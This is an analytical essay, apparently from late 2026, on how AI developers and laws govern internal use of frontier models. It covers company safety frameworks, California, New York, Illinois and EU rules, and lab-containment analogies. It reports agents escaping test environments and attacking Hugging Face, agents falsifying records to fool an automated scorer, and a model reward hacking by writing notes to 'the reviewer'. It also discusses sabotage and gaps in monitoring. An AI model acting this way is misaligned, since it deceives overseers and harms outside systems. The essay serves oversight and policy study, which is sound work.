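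New rockets present a similar difficulty, and the FAA handles it by using the record of comparable rockets. A rocket explosion is obvious, but Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its break-ins. Developers also change their models often, so a safety record can be out of date as well as incomplete.

The harm from a failure is also hard to estimate because an agent on the internet, unlike falling debris, has no limited range. Copies of a model can share the same flaw and work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, so the damage from one agent is a poor guide to the damage from hundreds.

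Regulators can set strict requirements without an estimate of the probability of harm. The EU's laboratory rules state that the nature and scale of the risks are "not yet fully known", so they require case-by-case assessment and the stricter measures when in doubt. Laboratories may also be a closer comparison to AI than rockets are. Stix and colleagues include biological agents among the hazards most similar to AI because of how quickly, widely and irreversibly the harm can spread.

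### Containment suits only some AI work

Laboratory containment works because microbiologists know how pathogens get out. Filters stop them from escaping through the air, heat treatment kills them in waste, and showers and changes of clothing stop staff from carrying them home. Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent can search for a way out, which might be a network connection, a stolen password, a published software package or a person it persuades. Developers can block the routes they know about, but OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to get online.

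Ordinary checks could still prevent some incidents. EU laboratories must test their containment equipment and, where necessary, look for live organisms outside the barrier. A similar test of the network connection would probably have revealed the configuration error behind Anthropic's break-ins.

A helpful-only model on an isolated machine is fairly close to contained use. Testers can ask it dangerous questions without giving it any way to act on the outside world, much as a microbiologist can study a virus in a sealed cabinet. The machine still needs protection against theft, because a dishonest employee could leave with a copy of the model's weights or its answers.

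Coding agents are harder to contain because, to be useful, they usually need access to the company's code and computers, and often to software from the internet. Cutting those connections would protect outsiders but also stop much of the work.

EU containment must limit contact with the outside and provide a high level of safety. Restricted permissions and monitoring meet the first requirement for an AI agent, since contact doesn't have to be eliminated. For moderate and high risks, an authority decides whether the containment meets the second requirement before the work begins.

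EU rules on genetically modified organisms depend on whether the organism is contained, whereas the term "internal deployment" depends on who may use a model. A company that spreads modified bacteria on its own field has made a deliberate release, even if only its employees go there. A laboratory that sends a modified micro-organism to another laboratory for contained use has not placed it on the market. By this standard, an internal agent with open access to the internet is closer to a field trial than to a laboratory experiment. A developer could widen such an agent's access step by step, but this would be safe only if the developer could reliably tell whether the previous step had caused harm.

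## What do AI companies require for internal use?

AI developers generally decide for themselves when their staff may use a new model. They set out some of the conditions in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some laws now require these frameworks, but the companies write the contents. By contrast, a laboratory in the European Union needs written consent from an authority before it starts moderate- or high-risk work with genetically modified micro-organisms.

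According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Neither kind of rule fits internal use well, because staff may already depend on a model that the company has not finished training or decided to release.

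### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) names four dangerous capabilities. The first is helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third is carrying out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, which requires extensive access and some skill at deception. The fourth is automating research or dramatically speeding it up.

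For now, Anthropic expects the sabotage threshold to matter most inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. It is less strict about misuse by staff. At the two weapons thresholds, it recommends that developers show that outsiders could not do much more harm by using their products or stealing a model's weights. It recommends showing the same for malicious employees only at the research threshold. At that threshold, developers would probably need an internal usage policy and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass.

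This order is hard to justify for weapons. A model that can help a customer build a weapon can help an employee too, and the employee may have access to a version without filters.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It plans to keep its existing biological safeguards and describe its monitoring in regular risk reports. Anthropic also plans that, by the time a model reaches the research threshold, it will log all critical development work and have AI check the logs for misconduct by staff or models.

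In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its main security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic must publish analyses of some internal models, but it can give staff access first. It must issue a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed. A greater ability to help with biological weapons would not trigger this requirement for an internal model, though it could for a released one.

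Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and any resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Some internal users therefore have a way to object, but outsiders have no part in the decision.

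### OpenAI's two levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and it needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

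According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High biological ability would need security against theft during development, but would need safeguards against misuse only before external release. Staff could therefore use such a model for months without the filters that would apply to customers. High hacking ability is probably an exception, as it would also require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. High ability at AI research would require only security controls.

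OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Delaney and colleagues note that it also describes safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. However, Google presents these safeguards as illustrations, so they are closer to plans than commitments.

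Meta's framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but has no threshold for a model that sabotages its developer's work. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the framework's critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control and includes numerical thresholds, but METR found no conditions in it for halting development.

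| Developer | Rule most relevant to internal use | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater sabotage or research risks | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Protect Critical models during development | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Illustrative safeguards for high-stakes internal use | In force December 2025 |
| Meta | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be reduced | In force December 2025 |
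| xAI | Numerical thresholds, with no condition for halting development | In force December 2025 |

### Answers to a survey

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies how their safety requirements for internal use compared with those for external use. By July, three had answered. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, said it had formal but less strict requirements for internal use. xAI said it had none. OpenAI referred to its *Preparedness Framework*.

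A company's formal rules don't always reflect the safeguards it uses. Zhipu reported filters against misuse, limits on access to helpful-only models, analysis of all internal use, and live monitoring that could replace suspicious outputs. xAI reported only that it kept records of internal use for at least 30 days.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a second edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey later in 2025. As in the first edition, one company said it had no formal requirements, while another said it required the same risk management effort for internal and external use. Two companies gave staff access to helpful-only models only for a limited time and a legitimate research need. Another wrote that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. One company said all outside safety tests came before broad internal use, one said some did, and one said they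 came afterwards.

In these answers, companies describe their own practices, and even "the same effort" doesn't have to mean the same safeguards. A company could assess an internal model as carefully as a public one and still decide that staff don't need a filter.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI gave the same answer both times. It wrote that Critical models "will require additional safeguards (safety and security controls) during development", and added, "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability". It expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model.

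That answer is out of date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra was at that level, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

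OpenAI seems to have updated the framework later than it had expected. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company was preparing a new version and tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. The September announcement still linked to the April 2025 explanation of the framework.

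A rule like this also offers no protection until the company recognises that a model has crossed the threshold. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the framework's strictest requirements did not apply.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, instead sorts safeguards by stage. The company describes isolating models during research, then testing their alignment and closely monitoring them during internal deployment. Of the headings for the three stages, only the one for external deployment mentions misuse. This approach gives internal use its own safeguards at every level of capability, but they focus on risks from the model rather than from a dishonest employee.

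### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Claude Mythos Preview went through several checks besides the 24-hour alignment review before its internal release on 24 February 2026. That month, Anthropic discarded three days of training because the model had begun to cheat for higher rewards. It was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before this behaviour and changed the training tasks.

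Once staff had the model, Anthropic used their experience as evidence about it. The system card it published in April drew on tests, automated monitoring and reports from pilot use. Anthropic also wrote a separate risk report on whether the model might take actions that contributed to serious harm, such as leaving hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

In early April, more than a month after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic put security ahead of other work across the company, partly because well-resourced attackers might now want to steal the model. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that held model weights or customer data, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

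After announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic meant to limit its use to selected partners. But a few contractors at data-labelling firms had found a flaw that let them use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get the model's weights or any customer data.

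### Model 2, for internal use only

The internal-only model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is called Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before internal use and first made it available only where the company had better controls. This resembles the European rule of reducing containment step by step. But the review was much shorter than one before a public release. Mowshowitz reports that it consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. The evidence came mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. He welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, which could be the most dangerous stage.

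Anthropic has a practical reason for a short review, since some problems appear only when people use a model for real work. But The Next Web reported that the company had not put Model 2 through its full tests for a public release. It may never do so, because no release is planned.

### Why staff use models that refuse less

Developers keep helpful-only models partly to measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The finished model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need. The helpful-only result is more reassuring, because a user may find a way around a refusal and someone who steals the model can train it away.

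Engineers also need such models to build safeguards. To make a filter that recognises dangerous answers, they need examples of them, which a model that refuses won't provide.

Some research requires a model that behaves badly. Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 tasks from its own training systems that models could complete by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated environment and attacked other systems. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less in simulations of the hacking incidents. The experiment supported the company's suspicion that cheating in training can lead to much more serious misconduct. Another model simulated the result of every action, so the misbehaving model never touched a real system.

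None of these reasons requires weaker protection for outsiders, because a developer that removes refusals can add containment. Anthropic mostly learned this after its models broke into other organisations' systems. It admitted that it had largely relied on a single protection, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic has since added several more requirements for hacking tests, whether run by the company or by outside testers. By default, a model has no internet access, and staff must verify this before each test. They also check that the task is possible, which some tasks in OpenAI's test were not. The model must be told not to use the internet, rather than told that it has no connection. In its own tests, Anthropic also runs a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

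### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

Anthropic has also given people unfiltered models by mistake. It introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

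The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the records that would have let Anthropic notice the problem. The outside firms that supplied the contractors were responsible for vetting them, but many could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker the filters were meant to stop.

Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers, and 62 did not. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk.

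That conclusion is plausible, but the check had a weakness. Anthropic concedes that one of the outside firms could probably have hired a malicious person as a red-teamer. Staff left about 350 of the flagged red-teaming conversations unread, and a sample of 30 could easily miss a few bad ones.

The episode weakens the argument that a developer can relax safeguards for internal users because it knows who they are. Anthropic had not vetted these people itself, and most of them had no need for an unfiltered model. In its February risk report, Anthropic had not considered the rating platforms as a source of risk.

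### What Anthropic's risk reports conclude

System cards mainly cover a model's abilities and behaviour. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also assessed its security and other safeguards, and rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low. It gave the same rating to the risk from automated research, because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job.

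The evidence for that claim was thin. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model already did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer informative. The claim therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They knew the work well, but 16 colleagues at one company are a small and not very independent sample.

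By August, Anthropic had a better test, built from real problems its staff had solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8 percent of them, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85 percent.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited the break-ins during hacking tests, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected greater uncertainty. It also revised its February rating to "low".

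Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misconduct, that severe misalignment would probably have shown up by now, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of the rest. Mowshowitz accepts parts of this but is inclined to call the risk medium. He doubts that the company would notice serious misconduct, since it had not noticed that its hacking tests were connected to the internet. He also objects that the analysis covers intentional harm but not the damage a model does incidentally while pursuing another goal.

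The ratings are hard to compare with anything else. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". The ratings also have no numbers attached, unlike Britain's limits of tolerable risk, so an outsider can't tell how much risk Anthropic is prepared to accept.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the report with internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the section as candid overall but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not restore the incident. Even when it criticises the company, a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

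Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic has had more to explain than its rivals, partly because it has disclosed more. The Next Web found no comparable disclosures from other developers about failures in their own safeguards. Those developers may have had fewer failures, not looked for them, or not published what they found.

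### What outsiders still don't know

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how many staff can use internal models and how senior those staff are. They also want developers to disclose how long agents usually work without human direction, and what share of changes to the code that trains new models are reviewed by a human expert.

AI companies have published only partial information about their internal use of models. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later versions. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made staff about four times as productive on average. These statements show that internal models do important work, but not what the models can change or who checks the result.

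Even the August risk report left some of this unclear. Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes a large majority of the code the company adopts and that another Claude model reviews changes. Mowshowitz inferred that people no longer review most of the code. If so, an engineer's approval may no longer do much to prevent sabotage.

Developers have reasons to withhold some details. A description of where monitoring is weakest could help a malicious employee, or a misaligned model that comes across it. Figures on how much computing power a company uses for internal models could reveal its strategy and push rivals to move faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public rounded figures and summaries, and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the rest. Delaney and colleagues would put most information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators.

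A rough count of the people who can use each kind of model doesn't raise these concerns, because it would be of little use to a rival or a thief. Preparing the count could also help the developer. If Anthropic had needed to list everyone who could use its models without biological filters, it might have found the 50,000 contractors before it published its February report.

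## What does the law require of internal use?

Most product safety law takes effect when a company sells or releases something, but an AI model can do harm before then. Three American states have passed laws that mention internal use, and the European Union has one that may cover it. These laws mostly require a developer to write a safety plan, follow it and report on risks. None sets a specific level of safety that an internal model must meet.

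Legal requirements still usually take effect when a model is released. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their public release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers can choose whether to take part. A model meant only for staff, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would not go through this vetting because it would have no public release.

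A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 has a similar weakness. It would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But as Kwon and Casper point out, it would enforce this by banning developers from releasing a model without complying, which would not affect a model the company uses only internally.

### California's SB 53

California's law has separate triggers for release and internal use. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

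California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Giving access to contractors who rate a model's answers, like those at Anthropic, would therefore probably not require a report.

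Other duties apply even if the company releases nothing. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders.

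The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't see these summaries. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

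Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and New York's similar law require companies to describe their safeguards and follow their own safety plans, but set no minimum standard for those plans. A company that published a weak plan and followed it fully would be within the law.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The rule gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to put ambitious promises in a separate document instead of the framework.

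### Would the 2026 break-ins count?

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

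A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must report any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. It must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

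The 2026 break-ins may well fall outside this definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the provision on deception is likely to apply. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, but they did so during a hacking test, apparently to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could argue about whether the test was designed to elicit that behaviour and whether the falsification showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

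If a foreign government stole an internal model's weights, the theft alone would not meet the definition either. A developer would have to report the theft only after someone was harmed, when the warning would be less useful.

SB 53 does not replace other laws, including those on hacking, so a victim such as Hugging Face keeps whatever rights it had. But the law's new duties do little for outsiders who suffer ordinary harm, such as the loss of private data.

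### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and extensive amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had objected that the original act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

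The amendments brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) still differs in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. They must submit summaries every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, and renew it at least every two years. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and may add reporting requirements. That power could be more useful than the shorter 72-hour deadline, because the office could require more than summaries without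 a new law.

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), it is the first state law to require AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duty to register with the state and the whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

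Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

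The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and say whether it has substantially complied with the law. The audit should catch a company that promises to monitor its agents and doesn't, but it is less likely to catch one that never promised to, because Illinois, like California, lets the developer decide what its framework contains.

The state laws could also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

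### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

The EU AI Act does not clearly state whether it applies to a model that only the developer's staff use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and examines the arguments on both sides.

It is easier to argue that the Act covers internal use of an AI system than internal use of the model inside it. The Act applies to companies that put a system "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether its users are staff or customers. An American developer that gave an internal agent to engineers in its Paris office could therefore fall under the Act.

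The Act covers a general-purpose model only when a company places it "on the market". Pistillo argues that this phrase covers more than sales. It includes supplying a model free of charge for use in a commercial activity, and European Commission guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper add that, under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

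The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to sort meeting notes would probably qualify, but using one to write training code for the next commercial model probably would not.

Research is the main ground for an exemption. The Act does not apply to systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is meant for cases like a model that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave, not for a tool that speeds up commercial development. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion covers work before internal deployment, but not the deployment itself.

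On that reading, the Act would not have covered Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview before 24 February 2026, but it could have covered everyday use by staff in Europe afterwards. The provisions fit together well on this reading, but it is untested. A developer that kept an internal model away from its European offices to avoid the Act might still be covered, because another provision applies to systems whose output is used in the EU.

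### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. It binds only companies that sign it, though others must show compliance another way. If the Act covers internal use, the Code is more specific about it than the American laws are.

Delaney and colleagues point out that the Code defines "use" to include a company's use of its own model. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including models that copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. They must also treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of large-scale risk, and tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. Charnock and colleagues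 note that the Code also requires qualified outside evaluators.

Under the Code, signatories may continue developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that tolerates more risk has a looser rule. The Code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. If the company never does so, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a high-level description of its procedures.

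| Law | Applies from | Duties on internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework, regular summaries | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Framework, regular summaries, registration | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Framework, regular summaries, registration, yearly audit | 72 hours |
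| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Risk assessment and protection against insiders, if the Act covers internal use | 2 to 15 days |

### The White House accord

The newest American commitments are voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord also covers protection against unintended access to systems, which is what happened in the break-ins.

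The companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. According to Reuters, the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Those standards could supply what the state laws lack, if they specify details such as which agents a company must monitor. The auditors would also start a year before Illinois requires them. But nobody has published the standards yet, and a signatory that misses a deadline would break its promise without breaking a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*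 reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identify three structural gaps that can let internal models escape oversight: unclear scope, checks at fixed times on models that keep changing, and regulators who know much less than the companies. They wrote before New York amended its law and Illinois passed one, so the gaps are worth checking against the current texts.

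The scope of the European law is still unclear. Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the American laws is that nobody has defined "extensive" internal use. A company could call a model experimental while hundreds of engineers relied on it. But "extensive" appears only in the provision on reviewing safeguards before use. The duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries have no such threshold. The $1 billion and 50-person thresholds probably exclude more of what has gone wrong than the word "extensive" does.

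Fixed reporting dates are a more serious weakness. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. The Code of Practice handles this better because extra tools or computing power can trigger a new assessment. However, the company still decides whether a change is material.

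Three months between summaries is also longer than some periods of internal use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A developer could start using a similar model internally the day after sending a summary and release it before the next one was due. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis of some riskier internal models, which is less time than any of the state schedules allows.

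Regulators' lack of information is the hardest gap to close, because internal use gets little of the outside scrutiny that follows a release. California and New York receive summaries rather than test results, and their laws provide no independent way to verify the summaries. New York's register will list the companies officials can ask, but not the models those companies run.

Reporting deadlines can't ensure that officials learn of an incident promptly, because they start only when the developer notices it. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so even a 72-hour deadline would have left officials unaware for seven months.

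Illinois's audit, which begins in 2028, is the first real attempt in these state laws to let someone outside the company check its account. A yearly audit can still miss a monitoring failure that lasts a month. Until 2028, officials depend heavily on staff who speak up. The special whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer outside that group who sees an agent behaving strangely may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision.

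### Plans instead of limits

Radiation law, unlike SB 53, sets the safety limits itself. An American nuclear plant must keep each worker's dose below 50 mSv a year and each neighbour's below 1 mSv, and the operator can't change either limit by rewriting its safety plan. If radiation law worked like SB 53, each plant would publish its own dose limit and break the law mainly by exceeding it. A plant could then make compliance easier by choosing a limit of 200 mSv instead of 20.

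The law limits the radiation dose for both workers and people living nearby, though the limit for workers is higher. The AI laws set no safety standard for either internal use or public release, and they require less public disclosure about internal use.

There are good reasons for this lighter approach. Nobody has a unit for measuring AI risk, so lawmakers who set a numerical limit today would largely be guessing. Models change faster than legislatures can revise laws, which California has tried to allow for by requiring a yearly review of which models and developers its law should cover. Reports can also give officials evidence for writing better rules later.

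Strict rules could hamper useful research too. Developers often use an internal model for productive work while they are still studying and improving it. Kwon and Casper warn that drawing the legal line between research and use in the wrong place could burden legitimate experiments or leave an easy loophole. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and compliance costs money. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. In May 2026, Trump postponed a White House ceremony over concerns that an order could weaken America's technological lead. He signed a very similar order in June.

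Uncertainty is a better argument against precise limits than against minimum requirements. The ICRP set limits for workers and the public two decades before it could quantify the cancer risk, and corrected them later. The EU's laboratory rules set no numerical limit on risk, but they require particular forms of containment, and the stricter ones when the danger is unclear. Likewise, a legislature that doesn't know how likely an agent is to escape could still require a developer to verify that a hacking test is offline.

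The concern about research is a reason to define duties by what a model does. Kwon and Casper suggest that obligations could depend on whether a system performs work the company relies on, can reach sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. A company would then have few duties for an isolated experiment, however it labeled the experiment, and more for an agent with access to the training code. Regulators would still struggle to verify a company's description of its own systems. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to check but would correspond less closely to the risk.

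Cost is a weak objection for large developers. Smaller ones are already exempt from most of the state duties, and Kwon and Casper argue that large developers could apply many of their existing precautions for released models to internal ones. The need to protect company secrets is a better reason to keep inspections confidential than to forgo them. Nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a new medicine on people.

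## Which requirements should be looser, equal or stricter inside a developer?

None of the AI laws sets a safety standard for internal use, so lawmakers and developers still have to decide how strict one should be. Some people think internal rules can be looser than the rules for released models, some want them to be equal, and some want them to be stricter. They disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind.

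### The case for looser rules

The view that requirements should be looser for internal users is easier to find in company practice than in published arguments. Zhipu AI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that its formal requirements for internal use were less strict. Kwon and Casper favour more oversight, but they describe the reasoning behind such choices, which is that a company can accept some extra risk in return for a more useful model because it controls the environment and its users are employees rather than anonymous members of the public.

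A filter on a released model has to withstand the most persistent of millions of users, who can open new accounts and share any trick that works. An employee who wants help with a weapon has to ask from a work account, and could lose their job and face prosecution. Filters also hinder legitimate work, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on their company.

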